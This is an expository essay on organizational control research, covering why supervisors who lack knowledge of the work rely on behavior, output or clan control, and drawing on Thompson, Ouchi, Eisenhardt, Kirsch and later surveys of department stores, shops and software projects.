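# Why supervisors who do not know how work is done judge it by its results

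## What a supervisor can check, and what each check requires

Research on organizational control is about how one person, usually a manager, gets another person's work to serve an organization's aims. A manager can check how people do the work or what the work produces. Each check requires different things of the manager, and since the 1960s sociologists, management scholars and economists have tried to work out what those things are and when managers use each check.

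The owner of a women's fashion shop may employ a buyer who, months before a season starts, looks through the manufacturers' collections and orders the dresses that the shop will sell. If the owner has never done this job and could not do it, they may sit beside the buyer at every showing, read every order form, and still not know whether the buyer is choosing well. After the season, however, the owner can count what sold, at what price, and how much is left unsold.

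Under behavior control, the owner would direct and judge the buyer by how the buyer does the work. Under output control, which some authors call outcome control, the owner would judge the buyer by measured results, however the buyer got them. The owner could also do little checking of either kind, look for someone with the right training and a real attachment to the shop, and rely on that person to want what the owner wants. Management scholars call this reliance on selection, training and shared values clan control. All three now appear in textbook material such as eCampusOntario's *Creating Organizational Control Systems*, which lists them as the basic types of control available to executives.

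### Seeing the work and understanding it

The owner at the showing sees everything the buyer does but lacks process knowledge, an understanding of which actions lead to which results. Process knowledge is different from behavior observability, which is how much of the conduct a supervisor can see.

Economists have mostly worried about whether the supervisor can see the work. They model a principal, who delegates work, and an agent, who does it. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, compared this model with the sociologists' account. In its simplest version, the principal sees what the agent does and pays for that conduct. If the principal cannot see it, the agent may shirk, and the principal has to either pay by results or buy information about the agent's conduct through cost accounting, budgets or another layer of management. Buying such information would not help the shop owner, who already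 attends the showing. The owner would have to learn the trade, or hire someone who knows it and then find a way to judge that person.

A former buyer who now owns shops in ten cities, by contrast, knows what good buying looks like but sees hardly any of it. Behavior control requires a supervisor both to see the work and to understand it. Kirsch (1996), in *The Management of Complex Tasks in Organizations*, found something similar in software projects, where the amount of behavior control depended on the combination of monitoring and the project sponsor's knowledge.

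### Thompson's two questions

The sociologist James Thompson set out the scheme behind most of this work in *Organizations in Action* (1967). His subject was broader than bosses and workers, and included how outsiders judge an organization and how an organization judges its own departments. In his scheme, the kind of test an assessor can apply depends on whether the assessor believes that people understand cause and effect in the work, and on whether the standards of good performance are clear.

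If the goal is clear and the causes are understood, the assessor can apply an efficiency test, which measures whether the department got its result with the fewest resources. This requires process knowledge, since the assessor has to know what resources other ways of working would have used. If the goal is clear but the causes are obscure, the assessor can apply only an instrumental test of whether the department reached the goal. If even the standards are unclear, the assessor has to rely on a social test, meaning the opinions of influential people.

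*The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019) lists the propositions in Thompson's book. The first in the chapter on assessment is that assessors prefer efficiency tests to instrumental tests, and instrumental tests to social tests. The instrumental test is the closest thing in Thompson to output control, and assessors settle for it when they lack the knowledge to test efficiency.

Other propositions in the same chapter fit less well with the idea that ignorance leads people to count results. When an organization knows that it does not fully understand cause and effect, Thompson expected it to judge a department by how well the department fits in with the others. If rules coordinate the departments, a department is judged by whether it follows the rules; if a schedule does, by whether it fills its quotas; and if departments adjust to one another as they work, by whether neighboring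 departments have confidence in it. Of these, only the quota measures output. Thompson also expected organizations to look for extrinsic measures, signs of quality from outside the work itself, when the people judging them lack the technical ability to assess performance.

Thompson reached these propositions by reasoning. Researchers later turned the two questions into something they could measure. For instance, Snell (1992), in *Control-Theory in Strategic Human-Resource Management*, gathered data from executives in 102 firms.

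### Ouchi's four cases

William Ouchi, a management scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, built a four-case table on Thompson's scheme. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (1979), he assumes that a supervisor can measure essentially two things, what employees do and what results from it. Thompson's question about cause and effect became "knowledge of the transformation process", or process knowledge. Ouchi replaced Thompson's question about clear standards with the ability to measure outputs. This second change matters because a company can know clearly what it wants from its scientists but have no way to measure it this year.

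With process knowledge across the top and output measurability down the side, the four cases are these:

| | Perfect process knowledge | Imperfect process knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **High output measurability** | Behavior control or output control (Apollo program) | Output control (women's boutique) |
| **Low output measurability** | Behavior control (tin can plant) | Clan control (research laboratory) |

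Engineers in the tin can plant understand every step of production, so someone who sees the workers and machines follow the prescribed steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Behavior control is therefore enough. Ouchi places the plant in the row for work with results that are hard to measure, which is odd because tin cans are easy to count and test. Ouchi shows only that measuring the cans is unnecessary, not that it is difficult. Sterilizing surgical instruments would fit the cell better. Hospital staff know the temperature and time needed to kill bacteria, but they cannot test a scalpel for sterility without contaminating it, so a supervisor checks that the machine ran its full cycle.

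For the Apollo program, Ouchi assumed that engineers could specify each step needed to put a crewed capsule on the Moon and bring it back. The result is also easy to check, since the capsule either returns or it doesn't. When both checks are available, Ouchi's rule is to use the cheaper one. Checking whether a capsule has returned costs almost nothing, but a single failure costs so much that the program chose elaborate behavior control, with hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step. Even a clear measure of results is of little use for control if it arrives only after the loss.

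The boutique is the shop owner's case and matters most for supervisors who do not know the work. Nobody can write rules that would make a buyer successful. But the shop can measure each buyer's average markdowns (the price cuts needed to clear leftover dresses), inventory turnover (how quickly stock sells and is replaced), sales volume and profit margin. Ouchi therefore recommends output control, in which a superior watches these indicators for each buyer and orders corrections to the buyer's decisions.

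It is hard to see how the superior would do that last part. The owner learns from heavy markdowns that this season's dresses sold badly, but not which dresses would have sold better. The owner can warn or replace the buyer, or cut the buyer's budget, but cannot say what to order instead. The figures also depend on luck as well as the buyer's judgement, since a warm autumn hurts coat sales no matter who ordered the coats. Eisenhardt points out that Thompson's and Ouchi's framework omits this kind of uncertainty.

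Ouchi had seen control succeed with little knowledge of the process in the parts distribution division of a major company. Its purchasing department had a staff of 22 and bought about 100,000 different items a year from some 3,000 manufacturers. A purchasing agent would send a description of a part to three or four manufacturers, compare their prices, consider what the agent knew about each firm's honesty and past performance, and place the order. The agent could rely on competition among the bidders and did not need to find out whether a manufacturer made the part efficiently. In Ouchi's account, the agents' manager also had an easier job, because the manager could check whether each decision met the standard of lowest cost without following the steps behind it.

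The same division's warehouse employed about 1,400 people, and its foremen supervised by watching them work. A foreman could tell from people's behavior who was doing the job well, would stop to ask why someone was doing a task in a particular way, and would move workers from one job to another. Ouchi reads the difference in head counts as a sign of how much cheaper it is to control work through prices than through rules and surveillance. That is plausible for the agents' dealings with suppliers. For supervision inside the two departments, the head counts are, if anything, evidence against it, since managers made up a larger share of purchasing (three of 22 people, about one in seven) than of the warehouse (about 150 of 1,400, or one in nine). Relying on prices also saved less where only one or two firms could make a part, because bids were no longer a sufficient guide and the contract needed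 a more detailed evaluation.

### When results cannot be measured either

A supervisor in a research laboratory can rely on neither check. A large corporation cannot write down the conduct that leads to a scientific breakthrough. It can measure the eventual success of a discovery, but Ouchi estimates that ten, twenty or even fifty years may pass before anyone fully appreciates it. This year's results therefore give a director very little basis for promoting some scientists and discouraging others.

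The laboratory instead selects a few people whose long schooling has already taught them what to value, and keeps up the rituals of the profession. Ouchi's examples are the rough handling of newcomers in seminars, trips to meetings of professional societies, and writing articles for learned journals. Hospitals work similarly. Performance is ambiguous and much of the work is done in teams, so nobody can assess one person's contribution precisely, but doctors and nurses learn values along with skills in their training.

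Clan control is demanding. People acquire values more slowly than skills, so membership has to be stable, and the method works poorly when turnover is high or the workforce is very mixed. Ouchi (1980) later based the choice among markets, bureaucracies and clans on how ambiguous performance is and how far people's goals diverge. When nobody can judge performance well, the people involved have to want nearly the same thing.

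So a supervisor who does not understand the work cannot always judge it by its results. Ouchi's table recommends the kind of control that would work in each case, but supervisors can ignore it. A laboratory director can still count journal articles and pay by the count, which turns one of Ouchi's ceremonies into a poor output measure. Ouchi warned that where precise measurement is impossible, a control system that relies on it will probably reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior".

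### Two claims that can come apart

The idea that supervisors who do not know how work is done judge it by its results contains two separate claims:

- A lack of process knowledge rules out behavior control.
- A lack of process knowledge increases output control.

The claim about behavior control needs some qualification, because a supervisor can enforce some rules of conduct without understanding the work. In the parts division, the purchasing supervisor strictly reminded every agent never to accept a gift from a supplier, and someone who knew nothing about purchasing could enforce that rule. A supervisor can also rely on other people's knowledge by holding workers to a manual written by people who understood the job. Without such help, though, a supervisor who does not know how the work is done cannot tell from the conduct whether the result will be good.

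It is also unclear whose ignorance matters. Ouchi wrote that successful buying is "beyond our understanding", as though nobody understood it. Eisenhardt renamed the dimension task programmability, which makes it a property of the task. But a shop owner may not understand choices that any retired buyer could explain. Measuring how routine a task is therefore does not show what the supervisor knows about it, and the tests that researchers ran from 1985 onward differ on this point.

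The claim about output control is weaker, even under Ouchi's own scheme. Suppose a supervisor who does not understand a task replaces one who does. If the output is measurable, the old supervisor could judge either conduct or results, but the new one can judge only results, so output control increases only if the old supervisor had been relying on conduct. If the output is not measurable, the change of supervisor is a move from behavior control to clan control in Ouchi's table, and output control does not increase unless the new supervisor starts counting something anyway.

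Supervisors can use both kinds of control together, although this reasoning also assumes that one replaces the other. Ouchi's warehouse foreman watched his workers during the day, then checked each one's output record that evening to confirm what he had seen. He understood the work but still wanted the figures. Supervisors may collect results for reasons other than ignorance of the work, and research in department stores in the 1970s had already found one such reason, which was that managers needed evidence of performance they could show to others.

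## 1975 to 1978: output figures as evidence for superiors

Department stores are a good place to study both kinds of control. A manager can watch a clerk serve a customer, and the store also records its sales. Above that manager are further layers of management, up to a head office whose staff may never meet the clerk. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, surveyed employees at five levels of hierarchy to find out when managers rely on each kind of control. According to Roller (1995), in *Management and Supervisory Control*, 2,398 employees in 197 departments of five stores answered the questionnaires, including 329 managers.

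### Instruction and evidence

Managers used more behavior control when they knew more about how the work was done. Ouchi and Maguire's explanation is that managers who understand the work can instruct the people doing it. For example, a shoe department manager who knows why a customer left without buying can tell the clerk what to do differently next time, but a manager who doesn't know can't give that advice, even after watching the whole exchange.

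Output control varied instead with the manager's need to provide legitimate evidence of performance, meaning evidence that other people in the company will accept. A department manager who tells the store manager that the shoe clerks are excellent is partly praising their own supervision, and the store manager may discount the praise. A sales total does not depend on the department manager's opinion. Upward accountability, a supervisor's duty to show superiors evidence of performance, is therefore a reason to collect figures even when the supervisor understands the work perfectly well.

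In the survey, output control depends on what a supervisor has to show superiors, whereas in the four-case table that Ouchi published four years later, the choice of control depends on what a supervisor can understand and measure.

Ignorance may still matter, because a department manager may count sales for a store manager who does not know how the work is done. If the store manager knew the shoe trade as well as the department manager does, and had time to visit the department, the two could discuss how the clerks were working and the figures would matter less. This is a plausible extension of the finding, which only ties output control to the need for evidence and does not explain what creates that need.

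The employees' answers about job satisfaction suggest another way process knowledge matters. Control in general was associated with slightly higher satisfaction, and with low satisfaction only where employees thought the supervisor using it was unfair or inexpert. The effect of behavior control depended on what the supervisor was like, and the effect of output control depended on how closely the job was tied to other people's jobs. A clerk may well accept correction from someone who knows shoes and resent it from someone who doesn't. So a supervisor who watches without understanding the work risks annoying people as well as wasting time, which is a reason to watch less but doesn't by itself justify measuring output more.

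### Whether watching and measuring replace each other

The sociologist Peter Blau had argued in 1956 that the two kinds of control can substitute for each other. For example, a manager with a reliable sales record for each clerk has less need to spend time watching the clerks. Roller, drawing on other researchers, similarly argues that organizations can rarely afford to monitor the same thing twice.

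Ouchi and Maguire found that managers who measured output more did not watch their workers less. The two kinds of control varied independently, and different conditions predicted each. Ouchi and Maguire concluded that the two are not substitutes, because they serve different functions. A manager learns what to correct by watching a clerk, and gets something to report from the sales figure.

However, the independence of watching and counting across a large group of managers is weaker evidence against substitution than it looks. Conscientious managers may do a lot of both and distracted managers little of either, which makes the two kinds of control rise and fall together. If each manager also watches less when counting more, because time is limited, the two tendencies can cancel out and leave no visible relationship. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same managers through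 a change, such as the installation of registers that recorded each clerk's sales. Eisenhardt's 1985 study did find substitution, which reopened the question.

Some later surveys have the opposite problem, because their measures force a trade-off between types of control. In *Management Controls in Hierarchies*, Flassak, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed managers in a large professional services firm headquartered in Germany about action controls (close to behavior control), results controls (close to output control), training and shared values. They then expressed each as a share of the manager's total, so a higher share for one meant a lower combined share for the others.

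Among middle managers, the share for action controls had a correlation of −0.41 with the share for results controls. This is weak evidence that managers who measure more also watch less, because the four shares have to add up to 100 percent. If four such shares vary by equal amounts, the average correlation between them must be −1/3, and −0.41 is only a little beyond that.

### Why results matter more near the top

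Ouchi and Maguire also found more output control and less behavior control at higher levels of the organization. Employees at lower levels felt more controlled than those higher up.

This pattern has two possible explanations, and only the first links output control to ignorance. A store manager may judge department managers by sales because running a department is too complicated to judge by watching. Or the store manager may do it because head office will ask for the store's sales next week, which would be an effect of upward accountability. The complexity of the work rose so closely with level in the hierarchy that Roller considers it impossible to tell from the survey which of the two matters more.

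Separating the effect of complexity from that of rank would require people who do complicated work at the bottom of the hierarchy, such as a watch repairer in a department store. The department manager probably cannot judge a repair by watching it being done. If complexity leads to output control, the manager should pay attention to how many watches customers bring back, but if rank matters instead, the manager should treat the repairer much like a sales clerk. A store employs very few people like this, so even a survey of 2,398 employees would not include many.

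The pattern may not hold outside department stores either. In the German firm, senior managers rated their subordinates' results as easier to measure than middle managers did (4.97 against 4.68 on a seven-point scale), and the conduct of the work as harder to follow (4.25 against 4.63). Both differences should lead senior managers to rely more on results controls. Yet these controls made up almost the same share of control for senior managers (20.9 percent) as for middle managers (20.8 percent), and senior managers gave slightly more weight to action controls. This may be partly because Flassak and colleagues counted reviews of plans as action control, and it is much easier to review a plan from a distance than to watch someone on a sales floor.

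### Why large companies have more complete figures

In 1977 Ouchi turned from individual employees to whole companies, using data on 78 department store companies. He argued that earlier writers had confused structure, the way a company divides its people into levels and departments, with control, the process of monitoring and evaluating what people do or produce. He found that structural characteristics, along with the kind of customers a company served, accounted for about a third of the variance in control.

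Larger companies made more use of output measures, apparently because of their structure. A large company has more levels of management and more separate departments. Companies with more levels and departments had measures that covered more of the work, and companies whose measures covered more of the work used output control more.

Ouchi suggested that the reason was the need to compare departments. The head of a small shop that sells only shoes can discuss shoes with everyone in it. A head office with forty departments has to decide whether furniture or cosmetics deserves more floor space. It can do this by comparing sales or profit per square foot, but not by comparing how well people sell sofas with how well they sell lipstick. This would also explain another of Ouchi's results, that companies in which people within a department did similar work had less complete measures, since there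 is less need for a common unit when everyone does the same job.

The number of written rules and procedures, by contrast, had no relation to output control. This supports Ouchi's point that whether control targets behavior or output is separate from whether it is personal or impersonal. For example, a rule that clerks must greet every customer within a minute is impersonal but governs behavior, while a shop owner who counts the empty shoe boxes at closing time checks output in person.

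In the 1977 research, companies with more process knowledge relied less on output control, which is the study's most relevant result for the claim that ignorance increases output control. The 1975 survey had attributed output control to accountability, and here ignorance appears to play a part too. But only one person in each company filled in the questionnaire, so that person's view of how well the company understood its work had to stand for the views of all its managers. Company size could also produce the relationship without any effect of ignorance. A large company may use more output measures because of its size, and the person answering for it may know less about the sales floor.

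Flassak and colleagues had separate answers from each manager and did not find the same thing. They asked managers whether they could see what subordinates did, could tell good workers from bad ones by watching, and knew how the actions led to results. These questions mix behavior observability with process knowledge, so they don't test either one cleanly. Managers who scored one point higher gave action controls a share about 1.1 percentage points larger. Their share for results controls was about 0.3 points smaller, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In this firm, managers who reported seeing and understanding less of the work relied less on action controls, but not clearly more on results controls.

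A manager with many subordinates also has less time to watch each one, and the same survey gives some support to this simpler effect of size. Each additional subordinate was associated with about 0.1 percentage points more for results controls and about 0.1 points less for action controls. The effect is small, since a manager with fifteen subordinates would give results controls only about one point more than a manager with five. It also disappeared in teams whose members differed widely in how measurable they thought their own results were. This need not conflict with Ouchi's argument about comparison, which concerns head office rather than the manager of a single team. Head office may want one measure for shoes and furniture because the departments differ, while a manager whose own team does very different jobs may find that one measure suits only some of them.

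### How a sales figure travels up the hierarchy

Ouchi also argued that as a company grows, it adds levels of management and loses some control at each one. Managers will therefore turn to output control, he wrote, "which is less susceptible to this form of loss".

Small losses at each level of a company can add up quickly. If each level passes on 90 percent of what the level above intended, 81 percent reaches the bottom of a company with three levels, after two handovers, and about 35 percent reaches the bottom of one with eleven levels, after ten. The 90 percent is only an assumption. Evans (1984) simulated organizations of three to eleven levels, using a control-loss model from the economist Oliver Williamson, to see how much arrangements such as mentoring could reduce these losses.

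Information can also get lost as it passes up a hierarchy, and this affects information about conduct differently from information about output. An invented example involves a clerk, a department manager, a store manager and a head office.

On a busy Saturday, a clerk in the shoe department talks a customer out of buying a pair that pinches. The department manager sees this and, having sold shoes, considers it good work despite the lost sale, because the customer will probably come back. On Monday, the department manager tells the store manager only that the clerk is good with customers. The store manager did not see the episode, came up through the furniture department, and hears something similar about most clerks. The store manager has room for perhaps one sentence about shoes in the report to head office, and writes that the department is well run. Head office cannot compare this with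 a remark about another store, because the manager who made that remark may be easier to please.

The clerk also sold $1,900 worth of shoes that day. The department manager adds this to the other clerks' sales and gets $9,400. The store manager adds up all the departments' sales and gets $165,000, which head office compares with the totals from its other stores. Nobody above the department manager needs to know anything about shoes to do these sums. If someone at head office doubts the total, they can ask for the figures behind it and add them up again.

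Sales of $1,900 mean the same thing to everyone, but the figure can reach head office unchanged and still leave out most of what the department manager knew about how the clerk works. Head office cannot tell from the total whether the clerk was skilled or the weather was good, or that two customers will return their shoes on Tuesday. The customer who didn't buy the pair that pinched appears only as a lower total.

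The demand for figures passes down the same chain. When sales fall, head office asks the store manager why, the store manager asks the department managers, and the manager of the shoe department looks up what each clerk sold. Whether this manager knows the trade hardly matters, because a question about sales figures has to be answered with figures. Nobody at head office asks how the clerk dealt with the pinching shoes, so how closely the department manager watches the clerks is decided locally.

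### Control across three levels

If this account is roughly right, managers whose superiors judge them by output should judge their own subordinates by output. There is no reason to expect the same of behavior control. Ouchi's 1978 study compared levels of the hierarchy in 215 departments, using 2,363 questionnaires with responses averaged by department. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss, while behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next. Ouchi's further analysis suggested that behavior control depends on local conditions, which might include, for example, how many clerks in a department are new.

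The contrast probably should not count as independent confirmation of the 1975 survey. The number of questionnaires is so close to that survey's 2,398 that the two studies may well have surveyed largely the same people.

Ouchi studied "transmission" by comparing the kind of control that people used or experienced at different levels. He did not follow a sales figure and an observation up the hierarchy to see which arrived intact. The similarity between levels fits the accountability explanation, but it would also appear if a company gave everyone the same sales reports, if some merchandise were easy to count at every level, or if managers copied their bosses.

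The questionnaires themselves may explain the lack of consistency in behavior control. Most people in a store probably know whether sales figures count toward a raise, but they may disagree about how closely their manager watches them, and they don't see all of the watching. Noisy answers weaken any measured relationship between levels. Averaging answers within departments reduces the noise, but less so where only a few people answered.

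Flassak and colleagues tested the same idea by matching the answers of 316 middle managers' teams, counted once per survey year, with those of the senior managers above them. Senior managers who relied more on results controls had middle managers who also relied more on them, but there was no such link for action controls. The link for results controls agrees with Ouchi, but it was weak. For every ten percentage points more of the total that senior managers gave to results controls, their middle managers gave about 1.4 points more, after allowing for the kind of work the subordinates did. Reliance on results controls was therefore far from passing down with little loss. However, the German firm's managers may have more freedom than those in a department store, since the survey asked mainly about controls they chose themselves in dealing with people face to face.

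The accountability explanation fits other kinds of control less well. Training and development passed from senior to middle managers more strongly than results controls did, at about 2.4 points for every ten. Reliance on shared values passed down about as strongly as results controls, though that estimate is less certain. Neither produces a figure that a manager can add up and send to head office. Imitation or common company policy probably accounts for some of the similarity between levels, and if so, it could also account for some of what Ouchi saw in the department stores.

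### What a quarter of the variance leaves open

Ouchi later wrote that characteristics of the task and of the individual explained about 25 percent of the variance in the two kinds of control in the 1975 survey. Variance measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If someone used those characteristics to guess each employee's reported output control, the typical error would be about 13 percent smaller than if they guessed the average for everybody. For the 78 companies, where the share of variance explained was about a third, the typical error would be about 18 percent smaller.

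These results are respectable for questionnaire research. By comparison, the task and job characteristics that Flassak and colleagues used, together with the senior managers' own choices, explained only 7 to 12 percent of the variation in each kind of control. But much of the variation here could still come from other causes, such as company policy or a manager's temperament, or from people misreading the question. The company figure should also be discounted somewhat because the sample is small. With 78 companies, five characteristics unrelated to control would appear to explain about 6 percent of the variance on average by chance.

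A larger share would not have shown what causes what, because the researchers surveyed people only once. A manager who spends a lot of time watching clerks will learn how selling works, so behavior control may produce process knowledge as well as depend on it. Having sales figures could also create the need for evidence. Once a company has a good record of each department's sales, its executives can start asking department managers to account for them, and the managers will then truthfully say they need evidence of performance.

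Every department store has sales to count, so a manager who needs evidence for a superior can get it easily. Nearly all of these managers were in the row of Ouchi's table where output is easy to measure. We therefore learn little from the surveys about managers who have the same duty to report upward but no sales total to report. The head of a hospital ward or a school is in roughly this position. They could offer their own judgement as evidence, which superiors might not accept, or they could look for something else to count, as many public services later did under government targets, even if the number measures only a small part of doing the job well.

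## 1985 to 2002: tests of whether ignorance of the process changes the kind of control

The managers in the department store surveys differed in how well they knew their work, but the work was mostly the same, and every store recorded its sales. Between 1985 and 2002, researchers tested the same ideas where jobs or supervisors differed more, first in small shops and then in software projects, which people who cannot program often have to oversee.

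### Salary or commission in 54 shops

Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty stores in a suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area and got usable answers from 54. The stores sold goods such as cameras, cheese, shoes and toys, and had about eight employees each. In 33 of them, salespeople earned a salary or an hourly wage, which Eisenhardt treated as behavior control because the pay does not depend on their sales. The other 21 paid partly or wholly by commission, which Eisenhardt treated as output control. The stores made little use of clan control, since they did not select salespeople rigorously and few salespeople stayed long.

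Eisenhardt expected stores to pay salaries where they could spell out the selling job in advance, and reasoned that this is harder when customers need more service. A cashier in a toy shop does much the same thing with every customer, whereas someone selling cameras has to find out what each customer wants to photograph. To measure how fully the job could be spelled out, the store manager and, in most stores, one or two salespeople answered four questions about how much help customers got, how much effort customers put into choosing, how many minutes a salesperson spent with each buyer, and how long a newcomer needed to learn the job.

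Eisenhardt predicted that four conditions would make a salary more likely:

| Condition | How Eisenhardt measured it | F value |
|---|---|---|
| The store can specify the job in advance | The four questions about selling | 27.8 |
| The manager can easily watch the salespeople | Floor space, number of employees, salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 |
| Commissions are costly to administer | Number of stores in the chain, family or corporate ownership | 4.7 |
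| Sales are uncertain | Number of competitors, failure rates in that line of business | 3.6 |

An F value compares the variation between stores that a condition explains with the variation it leaves unexplained, so a higher value means a clearer link. All four links were in the predicted direction, though the evidence on uncertain sales was weak. Together, the four conditions explained 49 percent of the variance in how stores paid and correctly classified 45 of the 54 stores (83 percent) as paying salary or commission. Guessing "salary" for every store would have classified 33 correctly, 12 fewer. The improvement would probably be a little smaller in another shopping center, because Eisenhardt fitted and tested the rule on the same stores.

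None of the four questions about selling measures what the manager knows. The manager of a camera shop may have sold cameras for twenty years and be able to tell within minutes whether a salesperson is handling a customer well. A high answer to the question about training even suggests that someone understands the job, since somebody in the store usually knows how to teach a job that takes six months to learn. But the manager cannot write down the right conversation in advance, because it depends on the customer. Eisenhardt's clearest result therefore links commission to jobs that are hard to specify, which a supervisor may still understand well.

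Shops that give a lot of service also have a simpler reason to pay commission. A salesperson who spends forty minutes with a customer can influence a sale much more than a cashier can, so there is more effort to reward. Eisenhardt tested two other explanations, the price of the goods and the share of men on the sales staff, and neither predicted how a store paid. But price only partly reflects how much difference a salesperson makes.

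The commissions also depended on decisions that salespeople typically did not make, such as the choice of merchandise, its price and its advertising. If a boutique's buyer orders dresses that nobody wants, the salesperson's commission falls too. Eisenhardt took this as a sign that a viable store can hold people responsible for results they only partly control, and accept some dissatisfaction and turnover in return for more effort.

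### Whether the shops traded watching for measuring

Eisenhardt concluded that watching workers and measuring their results substitute for each other, contrary to what Ouchi and Maguire had concluded in 1975. Managers supervised more closely in small chains, where commissions cost a lot to administer relative to the size of the business. Eisenhardt interpreted this as managers watching more because they could not afford to pay by results.

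However, Eisenhardt measured supervision by the size of the shop and the number of salespeople per supervisor. A family shop with an owner and two assistants scores high even if the owner ignores the assistants. The link may reflect little more than the fact that small companies run small shops.

The two studies also measured different things. Ouchi and Maguire asked how much managers relied on watching employees and on figures, while Eisenhardt recorded how stores paid salespeople. A store that pays commission can still have a manager who watches closely, and in interviews at a neighboring shopping center, Eisenhardt found that store managers evaluated salespeople by observing them. Most of the commission stores also paid a basic salary. Stores may choose between salary and commission while their managers continue both to watch salespeople and to check their figures.

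### Clear standards and knowledge of cause and effect

Eisenhardt asked about the job, whereas Snell's 1992 survey went to executives. Thompson's two questions were whether the standards are clear and whether the person judging the work understands cause and effect. An executive's use of output control should depend more on the first than on the second.

An executive who has no idea how a regional sales team wins its customers can still use output control if they are quite sure that sales growth of 5 percent is good and 1 percent is bad. An executive who knows exactly how the team wins customers can use it too, provided the standard is just as clear. An executive who has neither the knowledge nor a standard still lacks a target, because not understanding the work doesn't supply one.

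People can be wrong when asked what they know. Haney (2009), in *Control of Information Systems Development*, allows for this by saying that a supervisor who uses behavior control must know enough to specify how to do the work, or believe they do. An executive who holds this belief mistakenly can still write a long manual of procedures. Behavior control may therefore depend partly on confidence, and supervisors who don't realize how little they know may not use it less.

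### Software sponsors who see the work but cannot follow it

Kirsch surveyed 96 people involved in 32 software projects to find out how much a sponsor's knowledge of software development matters. The sponsor, the person the team answers to, may be a former programmer or an accountant who has never read code. Kirsch argued that the theory of control was incomplete for a complex, nonroutine task like software development because it left out what the sponsor knows about the task. Whereas Eisenhardt had compared different selling jobs, Kirsch kept to one broad type of work so that differences in control could come from differences between sponsors.

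Kirsch also measured monitoring separately from knowledge, which made it possible to test whether behavior control needs both. Monitoring went with more behavior control only in combination with the sponsor's knowledge of systems development. Suppose that two sponsors, a former programmer and an accountant, read in a weekly report that the programmers have started writing code before anyone has finished the design. The former programmer may tell them to stop and finish the design, but the accountant doesn't know whether the report describes a problem.

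Kirsch's reported predictors of output control are how measurable the outputs are and how far the sponsor monitors behavior. They do not include the sponsor's ignorance of how a team builds a system. If ignorance leads supervisors to judge by results, it should predict more output control, because a sponsor who cannot judge the team's methods can still tell whether the system arrived on time.

Two definitions help explain why monitoring behavior would increase output control. Wiener, Mähring and colleagues (2016), in *Control Configuration and Control Enactment in Information Systems Projects*, define behavior observability in these studies as the supervisor's access to information that reveals what people are doing, and they count interim as well as final results as outputs. A weekly report contains information about both behavior and outputs. An accountant sponsoring the project cannot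 assess the database design the report describes but can see that the design was due on March 3 and arrived on March 20. Even a sponsor who understands none of the technical content can therefore exercise some output control by reading about the work.

A sponsor can check a delivery date without understanding software, but a system can arrive on time and then fail when a thousand people use it at once, or work well for a year and then prove nearly impossible to change. A sponsor has to know something about software to think of asking for a load test and to set a pass mark that is neither trivial nor unreachable. Process knowledge therefore makes better output control possible too. If sponsors who know more add output measures while those who know less rely on dates and budgets, the two tendencies could cancel out, and a survey would find no link between knowledge and the amount of output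 control.

Kirsch also measured self-control, in which people set their own goals and decide how to reach them. Its use did depend on the sponsor's knowledge, as well as on how measurable the outputs were. Kirsch found no link between clan control and any of the three conditions, which left open what sponsors do when they can neither follow the work nor measure its results.

### Clients who know less than the people they oversee

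Business clients increasingly led software projects themselves, though they usually knew less about building software than the professionals on the team. Kirsch, Sambamurthy and colleagues (2002), in *Controlling Information Systems Development Projects*, therefore asked whether findings from direct reporting relationships would hold for these clients. They surveyed 69 pairs, each a client and the leader of that client's project.

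Clients used more output control when they could measure outputs well, in line with the earlier work. They used more behavior control when they could observe the work, and also when they understood how people develop software. However, as Yiran (2016), in *Week 6 Kirsch et al. (2002)_Yiran*, notes in going through the hypotheses, the two conditions had separate effects and did not interact. This differs from the 1996 result. In the table below, invented scores for the amount of behavior control show how:

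| Supervisor | Pattern found in 1996 | Pattern found in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sees nor understands the work | 0 | 0 |
| Sees it without understanding it | 0 | 1 |
| Understands it without seeing it | 0 | 1 |
| Sees and understands it | 2 | 2 |

An accountant who attends the project meetings uses more behavior control under the 2002 pattern, but not under the 1996 pattern. The 2002 pattern is plausible because a client who cannot judge the design can still insist that the team follow the company's standard development method and get a signature at the end of each stage. This counts as behavior control in a questionnaire, even though it gives the client little protection against a bad design.

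The disagreement may also be due to chance. An interaction between two conditions is harder to detect than the separate effect of either one, and both surveys were small. If the combination of seeing and understanding accounted for an extra 3 percent of the variance in behavior control, a survey of 69 pairs would probably miss it more than half the time. With only 32 projects, the 1996 survey could have missed some real effects or picked up an interaction that would not appear in a second sample.

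Kirsch and colleagues had predicted that clients who could observe a lot but understood little would rely more on clan control, and the data supported this. These clients did not turn to output control in particular. In Ouchi's table, clan control is for work whose results nobody can measure, but here it depended on what the client saw and how much of it they understood.

One possible explanation is that watching people tells a supervisor about more than their technique. After six months of project meetings, an accountant may still have no opinion on the database but will know who takes the business's problems seriously and who does not. The accountant can also use the meetings to build a shared idea of what the system is for. Similarly, the shop owner who sits beside the buyer at every showing learns very little about choosing dresses but probably a lot about the buyer.

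This finding needs some caution because Kirsch's 1996 survey found no such link. Wiener and colleagues also list a 2010 survey of 95 projects by Kirsch and two coauthors. In that survey, clan control within project teams depended on how much the project manager observed the team, as in 2002, but also on the manager's knowledge of the business and its field. Observation therefore seems to be the more dependable condition for clan control. It is less clear whether ignorance adds to its effect, and the answer may depend on whether the manager is ignorant about software or about the business.

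### More output control, or only a larger share

In both software surveys, supervisors with more process knowledge used more behavior control, although in 1996 only in combination with monitoring. This supports the claim that ignorance reduces behavior control. But clients in 2002 still used some behavior control when they could see the work without understanding it, so ignorance does not rule it out.

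The claim that ignorance increases output control has much weaker support. Eisenhardt and the software researchers linked output control to measurable outputs, monitoring and the low cost of administering commissions, but none of them reported that it rose with the supervisor's own ignorance. The best evidence is still Ouchi's finding that companies with more process knowledge relied less on output control, which is based on one person's answers for each of 78 companies.

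Sihag and Rijsdijk (2018), in *Organizational Controls and Performance Outcomes*, repeat the standard point that a supervisor can use output control effectively without understanding the process. This is roughly true, at least where good measures already exist, but supervisors who understand the process can use output control just as well.

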